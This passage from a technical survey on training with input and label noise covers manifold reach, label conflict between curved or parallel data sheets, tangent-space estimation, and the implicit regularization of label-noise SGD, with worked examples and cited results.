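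*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a formula for the test error of models that train only their last layer, under a broad class of random changes to inputs and labels. When the model's features can represent the true function and the changes are right on average, the formula shows that adding variation in directions that carry little information about the label can reduce test error, while adding too much in informative directions increases it. Directions normal to flat data are an extreme case. Fresh noise in them doesn't affect the error on clean inputs, because that error doesn't depend on the weights in those directions.

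Morisset and colleagues also simulated models whose features could not represent the true function. Even when they replaced random input coordinates with noise, the main effect was lower variance, and bias hardly rose except at unrealistically high strengths. They attribute this to the models' already large bias, next to which the extra bias is negligible.

In a test on MNIST, a linear model predicted the central 25 pixels of each digit from the other 759. Training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) improved on plain ridge regression when there were few training images per input pixel. The ridge penalty was fixed at a low value, so the test doesn't show that noise beats a well-tuned penalty.

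### Harm from correctly labelled perturbations

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove that added data can raise the clean error even when every added example has the right label. They study linear models with more weights than examples, where many weight vectors fit the data, and use the shortest one. Gradient descent started from zero finds the same vector.

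In their three-dimensional example, the only training input is (0, 0, 1), so the first two weights stay at zero. If the true values of these weights are 1 and 0, and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 10, the clean error is 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the shortest solution sets both to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second gives weight to an irrelevant coordinate with high variance, so the error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

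The harm comes from choosing the shortest weights without regard to how much each coordinate varies. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it can't occur if the data varies equally in all directions or if the examples span the whole space.

Adding noise normal to flat data also leaves accuracy on clean data intact when the true function is linear and the labels contain no randomness. The minimum-norm solution for the clean data already has zero weight in the normal directions, so it fits the noisy examples too and doesn't change. With tangential noise, even perfectly corrected labels would not guarantee a lower clean error unless the training data covered all the tangential directions.

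Raghunathan and colleagues also trained image classifiers on perturbations chosen to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, this reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew, as one would expect if the loss came from too little data. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses a standard model to label additional inputs. A new model is then trained to stay close to those labels and resist perturbations. For linear regression without randomness in the labels, they prove that this does not raise the clean error above that of the standard model.

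### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

He and colleagues combine the cost on the manifold with the benefit off it. They assume isotropic noise of a single size σ, a fixed number N of noisy examples, and clean labels. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the error on the manifold plus the stability error, with each measured as a root mean square over test inputs. He and colleagues bound the error on the manifold by the training error plus terms of order σ and 1/√N. The stability error of a linear model is of order 1/(σ√N). Leaving out the parts that don't depend on σ, the bound is

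Aσ + B/(σ√N),

where A depends on the slope of g, and B on the part of the labels that the model cannot fit and on the size of the displacement. With A = B = 1 and N = 10,000, this sum is 0.2 at σ = 0.1, but 1.01 at both σ = 0.01 and σ = 1.

The term Aσ is appropriate when the label errors never cancel, as in a network that fits every noisy example exactly. If a model averages over the noise, its error on the manifold is only of order σ², so the best σ is larger than this bound suggests. Stability off the data still conflicts with accuracy on it in both cases, but each premise behind that conflict can be dropped.

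If noise is added only in directions normal to the data, instead of with one σ for all directions, the term Aσ disappears. On flat data, σ can then be as large as stability requires, but on a curved manifold the reach limits it. He and colleagues recommend adapting the noise to the geometry of the data where that is known. However, a wrong guess about the geometry can reduce accuracy. If the label depends on a direction in which the data only appear not to vary, noise in that direction removes a useful slope, just as weight decay does.

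With more data, the noise level σ can be reduced without losing stability. For N examples, the sum of the stability error and the error on the manifold is smallest when σ is proportional to N^(−1/4). The sum is then also proportional to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For ReLU networks, whose stability error falls more slowly, halving the sum takes about 1,000 times as much data if β = 0.4. If the error on the manifold is of order σ², these factors drop to 8 and about 180. The ReLU figures assume that the measured scaling law also holds for isotropic noise, but He and colleagues measured it only with noise normal to the manifold.

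Drawing fresh noise throughout training gives unlimited noisy inputs from the same clean examples. In a linear model, the normal slope then goes to zero for any positive σ, so σ can be small enough to leave the tangential slopes almost intact. But a smaller σ makes training slower. For data of variance 1, reducing σ so that the tangential slopes shrink by 0.1% instead of 1% makes the normal slope take ten times as long to shrink.

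Keeping a few fixed noisy copies of each example can be a risky compromise. In simulations of linear models, Lin and colleagues found the same kind of error peak as Dhifallah and Lu, but it almost disappeared with more than eight copies per example.

If the labels are random, a little fresh noise can improve both accuracy and stability. In the example with unit slope and unit variances, it lowers the clean error as long as σ² is below 2/(N − 1). This limit is 0.22 for ten examples but only 0.002 for a thousand, so the range of σ² that improves both narrows quickly as N grows.

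A linear model on flat data can avoid the trade-off by training with fresh noise first and clean data afterwards. In the running example, where clean training ends at w_x = 2 and w_y = 3, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the weights towards w_x = 1.82 and w_y = 0. After about 2,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, w_y is down to 0.003. Another 184 steps on clean data bring w_x back to 1.998, while w_y doesn't change because clean data gives it no gradient. In a ReLU network, the first layer's weights normal to the data also stay fixed during clean training, but the later layers keep changing and may amplify any remaining signal in that direction.

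Wiemann and colleagues tested schedules of this kind on image classifiers. Switching repeatedly between clean and noisy passes through the data gave better accuracy on clean test images than training on clean data alone. It also worked better than a single switch from noisy to clean data or a gradual change in the noise level. They suggest that the noisy passes encourage exploration while the clean ones keep the network from forgetting the features of clean images. Convolutional networks tended to gain more from impulse noise, and attention-based ones from Gaussian noise.

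## Curved data and conflicting labels

On flat data, normal noise of any size keeps the labels correct, because the manifold point nearest to a noisy input is always the point it came from. On curved data, this holds only up to a certain distance. Take a circle of radius 1 and a training point at (1, 0). If noise moves the point inward by 0.5, to (0.5, 0), the nearest point on the circle is still (1, 0). If noise moves it inward by 1.5, to (−0.5, 0), the nearest point is (−1, 0), on the opposite side, but the input still carries the label of (1, 0). If noise also moves an example from (−1, 0) inward by 0.5, that example lands on the same spot with the label of (−1, 0). *Label conflict* occurs when noise gives the same or nearly the same input different labels.

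### How far normal noise can go

The safe distance is the reach, r, which for a circle is the radius. Two parallel flat sheets 2r apart also have reach r, although neither bends, because a point halfway between them is equally far from both.

Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that the reach of a smooth closed manifold is set by either its tightest bend or its narrowest bottleneck, a place where two parts of the manifold face each other. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) equivalently gives the reach as the smaller of two lengths, the smallest radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest bottleneck. An ellipse 4 units long and 2 wide has a half-width of 1, but its ends bend with a radius of 0.5, so its reach is 0.5.

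Line segments normal to the manifold never meet if they start at different points and are shorter than the reach. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses this fact in its proofs. If the noise is normal to the manifold and shorter than the reach, each noisy input has only one possible source, so training on these inputs teaches the model the constant normal extension.

That function gets harder to learn well before the noise reaches the limit. At a distance s inside a circle of radius R, the circle's labels all have to fit on a smaller circle of radius R − s, so the constant normal extension is R/(R − s) times as steep along it. The slope is twice as large halfway to the centre and ten times as large nine tenths of the way there. Beyond the reach, two noisy inputs a tiny distance δ apart can have labels that differ by 1, and a network that fits both needs a slope of at least 1/δ.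 He and colleagues warn that too much noise on a curved manifold makes the optimisation ill-conditioned. They don't explain why, but steep slopes like these are a plausible reason.

The reach is a cautious limit on noise for two reasons. First, it is set by the worst place on the manifold, and other places allow more noise. At the middle of the ellipse's long sides, inward noise can be as large as 1. Second, the reach does not depend on the labels. If both sheets have the same label, noise that carries an input from one to the other does no harm. For classifiers, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) therefore uses the *decision axis*, a boundary that lies as far as possible from the manifolds of the different classes. The distance to this axis can be much larger than the reach. For example, a class whose images form a tight curl has a small reach, but labels conflict only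 if noise carries an image to another class.

### Two sheets with different labels

The damage is easy to calculate for two parallel sheets. Let the sheet at height 0 have label 0 and the sheet at height 2r have label 1, with equally dense data on both. Training adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. As on flat data, the best prediction is the average label of the possible clean inputs, which here is the probability that the input came from the upper sheet.

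A noisy input at height h came from the lower sheet with a likelihood proportional to exp(−h²/2σ²), and from the upper one with a likelihood proportional to exp(−(h − 2r)²/2σ²). Dividing the second by the sum of both gives

f*(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(2r(r − h)/σ²)).

On the lower sheet, where h = 0 and the correct answer is 0, the best prediction is

f*(0) = 1 / (1 + exp(2r²/σ²)).

| Noise | Best prediction on the 0 sheet | Normal slope there | Noisy inputs past the midpoint |
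|---|---|---|---|
| σ = r/2 | 0.0003 | 0.003/r | 2% |
| σ = r | 0.12 | 0.21/r | 16% |
| σ = 2r | 0.38 | 0.12/r | 31% |

Too much normal noise can reduce both accuracy and stability. At σ = r/2 the conflict is negligible, even though Gaussian noise has no maximum length and 2% of the noisy inputs end up nearer to the wrong sheet. At σ = r the prediction on clean data is off by 0.12. On a single flat sheet, the best function under fresh noise is exactly flat in the normal directions, so more noise never harms stability. Between two sheets, raising σ from r/2 to r makes the function almost 80 times as steep at the sheet, because it now starts changing towards the other label immediately.

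This immediately makes a regression model less accurate. If the labels were 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, it would predict 12 on the lower sheet at σ = r, where the correct value is 0. A classifier outputs only the more probable class, and with equally dense sheets f*(0) stays below 0.5 for every σ, so its top choice remains correct. Its confidence on clean inputs still falls from nearly 100% to 88% and then 62% as σ grows.

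The top choice fails when one sheet is denser. If the upper sheet has k times as much data as the lower one, the best prediction on the lower sheet becomes

k / (k + exp(2r²/σ²)),

which exceeds 0.5 once σ is larger than r√(2/ln k). For k = 2 this happens at 1.7r, for k = 10 at 0.93r and for k = 100 at 0.66r. From then on the classifier assigns every clean input on the sparse sheet to the wrong class. Even at lower noise levels, the decision boundary moves towards the sparse sheet. With k = 2 and σ = r it lies 0.65r above that sheet instead of r, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross it. Noise that suits the common classes in a dataset can therefore erase a rare one, and a good overall accuracy may hide this.

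### Whether high codimension makes conflict worse

The length of the noise normal to the data grows with the square root of the codimension, and for the heart pictures it is about 6.4 at σ = 0.1. If two flat sheets in that space are 1 apart, the reach is 0.5, and almost every noisy input lies about 13 times the reach from its source. One might therefore expect severe conflict between labels.

There is practically no conflict. To decide which sheet an input came from, we compare its squared distances to the two sheets. Every normal coordinate except the one that joins the sheets adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels. Only the noise along the joining direction matters, and its standard deviation is still 0.1, a fifth of the reach. The best prediction on the lower sheet is about 2 × 10⁻²², just as it would be for two sheets in three dimensions. The same holds for a circle in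 4,096 dimensions, where noise at right angles to the circle's plane never changes the nearest point. Staying within the reach is therefore sufficient but not necessary to avoid conflict.

High codimension can contribute indirectly by making room for more neighbouring sheets. The probability that noise moves an input closer to a particular parallel sheet at distance 2r than to its own is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of −r/σ. With many such sheets, the probability that the input ends up closer to any of them is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. For σ = r/6, this sum is below 0.1% even with a million sheets, whatever the codimension. The full length of the noise would matter only if the number of close neighbours grew exponentially with the codimension. That is geometrically possible, but a dataset can't have more separate pieces than it has examples.

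*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* links high codimension to adversarial examples through the directions in which a trained model can fail, rather than through conflict between training labels. One test in the paper measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the normal directions for classifiers trained on a dataset of circles. At codimensions of 1, 10, 100 and 500, the share of perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal directions was 88%, 97%, 96% and 93%. The first two figures are informative because a random direction in a plane would be that close to normal only 11% of the time, but at codimension 500 almost any random direction would be.

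### Noise that follows the surface

Tangential noise has its own difficulty with curved data, because a straight step along the tangent leaves the manifold. On a circle of radius R, a tangential step of length t ends at a distance of

√(R² + t²) − R ≈ t²/(2R)

outside the circle. With R = 1, a step of 0.1 leaves the circle by only 0.005, but a step of 1 leaves it by 0.41. The reach sets a general limit on this bending. By the formula from which Aamari and colleagues build their estimator, a manifold point at distance t from x lies at most t²/(2r) away from the tangent plane at x.

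Jacobsen and colleagues compare isotropic noise with three kinds that take the shape of the manifold into account:

- *Tangential noise* draws an isotropic step and removes its normal part. The noisy input lies on the tangent plane, and so slightly off a curved manifold.
- *Geodesic noise* starts with the same tangential step but bends it along the manifold. The input follows a geodesic, the curved equivalent of a straight line, as an aeroplane follows a great circle.
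- *Brownian noise* takes many tiny random steps along the manifold. Its total duration plays the part of σ².

They tested all of these on six surfaces in three-dimensional space: a sphere, a squeezed sphere, an irregularly deformed sphere, a fat ring with a narrow hole (the bead), a thin ring (the onion ring) and a Swiss roll, which is a sheet rolled into a spiral. For each surface they chose a target function and trained a small network with 64 neurons per layer on 200 points, or 40 for the deformed sphere. They drew new noise at every training step. The table gives the mean squared error relative to training without noise, averaged over five runs, at the best σ² for each method.

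| Surface | No noise | Isotropic | Tangential | Geodesic | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.00 ± 0.15 | 1.01 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.00 ± 0.26 | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Bead | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.09 |
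| Onion ring | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.18 | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors, which estimate how far an average over five runs typically lies from the average over infinitely many. The combined standard error for the difference between two methods is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On the Swiss roll, Brownian noise improves on no noise by 0.54, with a combined standard error of 0.19. That gap is almost three standard errors, which is fairly convincing even with five runs. The gap between tangential and geodesic noise is only 1.6 standard errors, so the benefit of bending the step is less certain.

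On the other five surfaces, every difference between training with noise and training without it is smaller than its combined standard error. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that noise along the manifold gives lower errors on "wigglier" shapes, citing both the Swiss roll and the deformed sphere, but the table supports this only for the Swiss roll. On the onion ring, every kind of noise did worse than no noise, though by less than one combined standard error. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that geodesic and Brownian noise were less sensitive to the choice of σ², which matters because users have to choose σ² without knowing the best value.

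The geometry of the Swiss roll explains much of its result. The target is the position along the spiral, so neighbouring turns have very different labels even though they are close together in space, like the two sheets. Isotropic noise pushes inputs across the gap, and no noise level that Jacobsen and colleagues tried gave a clear gain. Noise along the roll spreads each label over the sheet rather than across the gap, which helps a network with only 200 examples tell the turns apart. Tangential noise gives intermediate results because long straight steps leave the sheet towards the next turn. Geodesic and Brownian noise should give nearly equal results, as they did, because a Swiss roll can unroll without stretching, and on a flat sheet both procedures produce the same Gaussian distribution.

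The onion ring's target is 100 times the height above the ring's central plane. A network can learn this linear function of the three inputs without noise, so adding noise has little benefit. Noise can also do harm, because the target is so steep that moving an input 0.01 up or down the surface makes its label wrong by as much as 1.

### Clean accuracy without stability

Jacobsen and colleagues regard the off-manifold inputs that isotropic noise produces as unlikely or uninformative. That is reasonable for their aim of lowering error on the manifold, but stability requires training on those inputs. Noise that stays on the manifold avoids conflicting labels between neighbouring sheets, but it does not penalise the network's slopes in directions normal to the manifold.

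For example, suppose f fits the labels on a circle of radius 1, and add c(x² + y² − 1) to it. This term is zero everywhere on the circle, so it doesn't change the training loss on clean data or with any amount of geodesic or Brownian noise. But it changes the normal slope by 2c, which is 20 for c = 10. With tangential noise, the term does change the loss slightly, because the steps end just outside the circle. At σ = 0.1, the average squared displacement in the normal direction is 3σ⁴/4, or 0.000075. Isotropic noise of the same σ gives 0.01, about 130 times as much.

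The results for the six surfaces include the error on the manifold but not the change in output off it, so we can't tell whether the networks with the lowest errors were also stable. This would be easy to test in three-dimensional space, where a surface has only one normal direction at each point, compared with thousands for image data.

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* supports the view that a classifier needs both kinds of protection. For perturbations shorter than a limit that depends on the manifold, it bounds the risk that an adversary causes an error. If no normal perturbation of length up to ε can cause one, then

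risk under any perturbation up to ε ≤ ordinary risk + risk under moves along the manifold of up to 2ε.

The factor of 2 appears because a perturbed input is within ε of both the clean input and its own nearest point on the manifold, so those two points can be up to 2ε apart. Noise normal to the manifold addresses the condition in this bound, and noise along the manifold addresses the last term.

With known tangential directions, one can use both kinds of noise and choose their sizes separately. If P is the matrix that projects a step onto the tangential directions, the noise covariance is

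Σ = σ_T² P + σ_N² (I − P).

The tangential size σ_T can be set to whatever is best for clean accuracy, possibly zero. The normal size σ_N can be as large as the expected disturbances, as long as the noise doesn't move inputs towards points with different labels. For real data, P has to be estimated.

### Estimating the tangential directions

The standard estimation method is *local principal component analysis*, or local PCA. For each training point, it computes the covariance matrix of the nearest neighbours and takes the d directions in which they vary most. The remaining D − d directions are the estimated normal directions. If d is unknown, a common rule is to add directions until they account for a chosen share of the variance.

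The difficult choice is the size of the neighbourhood. A large neighbourhood includes the bend of the manifold, which tilts the estimate. A small one fails if the data already contains measurement noise, since the neighbours then scatter in all directions alike. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, turn this into a condition. For a neighbourhood of radius ρ and measurement noise with standard deviation ν per coordinate, the tangential variance ρ²/(d + 2) must exceed the sum of a curvature term, which grows as ρ⁴, and a noise term of

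ν²(√d + √(D − d)).

For a surface in three dimensions with noise ν = 0.05, the neighbourhood needs a radius of at least about 0.16, or roughly three times the noise. Enlarging it further reduces the error by including more points, until the added error from curvature outweighs that benefit.

When noise and curvature are together too large, no radius is suitable. Kaslovsky and Meyer call this limit a geometric uncertainty principle, and it depends on codimension. For a four-dimensional manifold that bends equally in all its normal directions, their condition allows measurement noise of up to 0.41 times the radius of the bend at codimension 1, but only 0.087 times at 4,092, the codimension of the heart pictures. These figures omit constants that depend on the required confidence. High codimension thus makes the tangential directions harder to find, though it doesn't by itself make labels conflict.

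Newer methods are designed to avoid choosing a neighbourhood. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) removes the sharp cut-off between neighbours and other points, so it needs no neighbourhood parameter. The paper compares its estimator on a torus with local PCA using 5 and 100 neighbours, and describes small neighbourhoods as accurate for clean data but extremely sensitive to noise.

Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, estimate tangential directions from the shape of the whole dataset. They connect nearby points into a graph and compute the functions that vary most slowly over it. On a thin, noisy tube around a manifold, these functions change along the tube and hardly at all across it, because any change across such a short distance would be fast. Their gradients therefore point in tangential directions.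 In experiments, the method was much more robust to noise than local PCA. One of the two theoretical arguments for it assumes that the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. It is still unknown whether the slow functions cover every tangential direction at every point.

Another approach is to clean the data first. *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026) moves each noisy point to a local average of its neighbours and proves that the remaining error is about dHν²/2, where H is the mean curvature. For a circle of radius 1 and ν = 0.1, this is 0.005. But the theorem requires a sample size of order ν^(−3d − 5), which for ν = 0.1 and d = 4 is 10¹⁷ points, up to a constant factor. This is too many for the guarantee to apply to image data in practice.

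### Moving the label along with the input

Once the directions and the curvature are known, one can also correct the label instead of keeping it. Kaufman and Azencot (2025), in *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression*, join each input and its label into a single longer list of numbers and treat these lists as points on one manifold. For each point they

1. find a neighbourhood of similar examples,
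2. estimate the tangential directions from it,
3. fit a quadratic function that describes how the manifold bends away from the tangent plane, and
4. take a random tangential step and use the quadratic function to return to the manifold.

The new point includes a label that matches its input, so a step along the manifold no longer pairs the new input with an old label that is wrong there. The quadratic correction makes a large difference where the manifold bends sharply. On a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.5 ends 0.118 outside the circle, but with the correction it ends within 0.008 of the circle.

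Across nine datasets, some with test data from a different distribution, the method matched or outperformed other ways of generating extra examples. It can save time by reusing one neighbourhood for a whole batch, though Kaufman and Azencot acknowledge that this makes the estimate less accurate. Like geodesic noise, it is designed to keep inputs on the manifold, so it doesn't directly train the network to be flat in the normal directions.

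### When the estimate is wrong

An error in the estimated directions makes part of the intended normal noise tangential. If the estimated tangent plane is tilted by an angle θ, normal noise of size σ has a tangential component of up to σ sin θ, which is 17% of σ for a tilt of 10 degrees. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) scores its estimates by the sine of the largest such angle, so the score is the largest possible tangential component as a fraction of σ.

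The consequences depend on whether the tilt is the same everywhere. In the linear model with one tangential and one normal coordinate, suppose the noise always points in the direction (sin θ, cos θ) instead of (0, 1). Training then removes the slope in that direction,

w_x sin θ + w_y cos θ = 0,

while the clean part of the data holds w_x at its true value. The solution is w_y = −w_x tan θ. With w_x = 2 and a tilt of 10 degrees, the normal slope ends at −0.35 instead of 0. Accuracy on clean data doesn't suffer, so a clean test would not reveal the error. Neither more examples nor a larger σ would remove it.

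If the tilt instead varies at random from point to point, the errors average out in w_y but still affect w_x, so the noise shrinks the useful slope a little, as weak isotropic noise would. For data of variance 1, σ = 0.5 and typical tilts of 10 degrees, the slope falls by less than 1%, compared with 20% for isotropic noise of the same σ. Even a rough estimate of the directions is therefore much better than none, provided its errors aren't systematic.

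An error in the estimated dimension d is more serious than a small tilt. If the estimate is too low, a tangential direction is mistaken for a normal one, and the full noise blurs the function along it. If the estimate is too high, a normal direction is mistaken for a tangential one and receives no noise and no penalty. Such errors are likely on real images, since estimates of dimension for the same photographs can differ severalfold, as they did for the face sculpture.

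The safe size of the noise is also uncertain. Aamari and colleagues estimate the reach by taking the smallest value of

(distance between two points)² / (2 × distance of the second point from the tangent plane at the first)

over all pairs of data points. A finite sample may miss the tightest bend or the narrowest gap, so with exact tangent planes this estimate is never below the true reach and is usually above it. Someone who sets the noise just below the estimate may therefore exceed the real limit. Aamari and colleagues also prove that unless something limits how abruptly the curvature can change, no method can estimate the reach reliably, however large the sample.

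In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Jacobsen and colleagues extend their methods to manifolds approximated with generative models and test them on MNIST's images of digits. Noise along the learned manifold improved results when the network was very large relative to the training set. According to their conference poster, the method also had a "manifold approximation gap". The learned manifold doesn't pass exactly through the real images, so every noisy example starts from an imperfect reconstruction of a digit. Training with the noise consistently gave better results than training on those reconstructions alone, which suggests that the method works but that the quality of the learned manifold limits it.

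## Random noise added to the labels

Unlike the noise discussed so far, *label noise* leaves each input unchanged and adds to its label a random number ξ with mean zero and standard deviation τ. It differs from label conflict, in which input noise moves two correctly labelled examples to the same place. It also differs from the mistakes people make when labelling data, which stay in the dataset and follow a pattern. For example, people confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0.

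If training draws a new ξ each time it uses an example, the squared loss becomes

(f − t − ξ)² = (f − t)² − 2ξ(f − t) + ξ².

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last one is τ²:

expected loss = (f − t)² + τ².

The constant τ² doesn't depend on the model, so adding it doesn't change the gradient of the expected loss or the location of its minimum. Input noise led to a slope penalty because it passed through f, which label noise doesn't do.

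Any benefit must therefore come from the path training takes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one random example or a small batch, so individual draws of ξ move the parameters, even though their effects cancel on average.

### From jitter to drift

The effect already appears in a model with two parameters, f = ab, and a single training example with label 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = 0.25. Without noise, training stops at the first such pair it reaches. Let r be the output minus the noisy label. With half the squared error as the loss, one step gives

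new a = a − ηrb

new b = b − ηra.

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms in the middle cancel:

new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

Without label noise, r goes to zero and the difference between a² and b² stops changing. Label noise keeps the average of r² at or above τ², so the difference keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²τ² per step until a and b are equal in magnitude. Starting from a = 4 and b = 0.25, with η = 0.01 and τ = 1, the difference takes about 22,000 steps to shrink tenfold, whereas an error in the output initially shrinks tenfold in 13 steps.

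The drift has a direction because each parameter's noise is proportional to the other parameter. Since a is large and b is small, b receives more noise than a, so b² grows faster on average. The loss then pulls the product ab back to 1.

In a general network, a step from a perfect fit on example i is ηξ∇_θ f_i, where ∇_θ f_i lists the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. The noise thus moves the parameters only in directions that change the model's outputs. Its covariance is proportional to the average of ∇_θ f_i ∇_θ f_iᵀ, which at a perfect fit is exactly the Hessian H of the training loss, its matrix of second derivatives in the parameters. The drift then arises as follows:

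1. The noise pushes the parameters off the set of perfect fits, hardest where the loss curves most steeply.
2. The loss pulls them back, also hardest where it curves most steeply. The two effects balance, which leaves a jitter of variance ητ²/2 in every direction in which the loss curves.
3. The jitter raises the average loss by half its variance times the trace of H, or (ητ²/4) tr H. Nothing holds the parameters in place along the set of perfect fits, so they slide slowly to where this extra loss is smaller.

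At a perfect fit, tr H is the average of ‖∇_θ f_i‖² over the examples. For the two-parameter model it is a² + b², which falls from 16.06 to its minimum of 2.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, identified this penalty. Their proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move only a distance of order η^0.4. That is too little to change the model's predictions when η is small. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long runs and larger learning rates. For batches of B examples, they show that training approaches a stationary point of

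training loss + (ητ²/B) R,

where R tends to ¼ tr H as η goes to zero. At larger learning rates, R penalises the steepest curvatures more than in proportion. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), the analysis covers the full time scale of the drift, about η^(−2) steps, and yields the path that the parameters follow in the limit of small η. An informal summary by Blanc and colleagues multiplies the penalty by the standard deviation of the noise, but the later formula and the two-parameter example both contain its variance.

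### What the drift can find

Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed large without the noise but fell to zero with it, long after training error did. They also trained small ReLU networks on 12 points in one dimension. Plain SGD produced a different curve from each random start, while SGD with label noise produced nearly the same simple, piecewise linear curve every time.

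Li and colleagues prove that label noise can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Their model has to learn a linear function of d inputs, only k of which matter, and its large initial weights would normally stop it from finding them. With label noise, it needs on the order of k ln d examples, compared with order d for gradient descent without noise. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) finds that label noise helps a similar model reach sparse solutions, but warns that too much can slow or prevent convergence. In the paper's experiment, the noise stops after 1,000 steps.

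Recent work changes parts of this account. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) calculates the drift in the two-parameter model for steps of finite size. Near a = b, the drift in the example is faster than the small-step theory predicts by a factor of 1/(1 − η), because the jitter in the output adds to r². This increases the rate by about 1% at η = 0.01 and doubles it at η = 0.5. Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size, has a different penalty under label noise. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that this penalty is closer to penalties that favour sparse parameters.

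The common claim that SGD noise drives networks towards flat regions, repeated in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), is too general, because it can fail in models with several outputs. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD reduces the fluctuation of its own gradients, not the trace of the Hessian. The two agree when there is one output, or when the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise SGD can settle on a much sharper solution than necessary. In their formula for a very deep linear network with two outputs, noise ten times as large on one output as on the other makes the final trace about three times the smallest possible one. (Their simplified approximation gives a factor of ten, because it takes the smallest trace to be a quarter of its true value.) They also saw sharpness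 rise with unequal noise in ReLU networks and transformers.

### The normal weights stay where they are

The outputs of a flat solution in this sense change little when the *parameters* move, whereas stability off the data manifold requires outputs that change little when the *input* moves in a normal direction. In the running linear example, the two are unrelated. The derivatives of f = w_x·x + w_y·y with respect to its weights are x and y, which don't depend on the weights, so tr H is the same for all weights and there is no drift. On clean inputs the gradient for w_y is zero, with or without label noise, so w_y stays at 3 and only w_x jitters.

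With two trainable layers there is a drift, but it still bypasses the normal weights. Take the network

f = aᵀW(x, y) = aᵀ(Ux + Vy),

where U holds the tangential columns of the first-layer matrix W and V the normal ones. The squared slopes of f in W add up to ‖a‖² times the squared length of the input, and those in a add up to ‖W(x, y)‖². On clean data, where y = 0,

tr H = average of ( ‖a‖²‖x‖² + ‖Ux‖² ).

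V does not appear, and it stays frozen as before, so the normal slope Vᵀa can change only through a.

Whether that helps depends on the starting point. In the running example, let the network have one hidden unit, f = a(ux + vy). The labels require au = 2, and the trace is smallest when a and u are both √2. Two networks can start as the same function, 2x + 3y, and end up very differently:

| Start | Normal slope at start | Normal slope after the drift |
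|---|---|---|
| a = 4, u = 0.5, v = 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 |
| a = 0.5, u = 4, v = 6 | 3 | 8.49 |

Both fit the clean data perfectly at the start and at the end, and both end with the smallest possible trace.

The same calculation works for a wide network. Suppose the d tangential coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the true slope has length c. Fitting the data requires ‖U‖ to be at least c/‖a‖, so the smallest trace for a given a is d‖a‖² + c²/‖a‖². This is lowest at

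‖a‖² = c/√d.

The updates to a don't depend on V, so a random V stays independent of a. If the entries of V also have variance 1/D and nearly all directions are normal, the length of the normal slope is about ‖a‖. This length starts near 1 under the usual initialisation. For d = 4, the drift lowers it to 0.71 if c = 1 and raises it to 2 if c = 8.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, that label noise progressively shrinks the first-layer weights of this kind of network. The noise makes the output weights oscillate, and the oscillation shrinks the first layer until the network behaves as if it had started with small weights. But their inputs are Gaussian in every direction, so no weights are frozen. When the data has no component in some directions, label noise can't shrink the corresponding columns of W.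 Zhang and colleagues also saw the first layer shrink in a convolutional network trained on 64 photographs, but that result doesn't show how much of the shrinkage was in directions normal to the data.

There is a general theorem that appears to connect the two kinds of flatness. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. Slopes in those weights and slopes in the input therefore share a factor, and at a perfect fit

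average ‖∇f‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖z‖²) · tr H,

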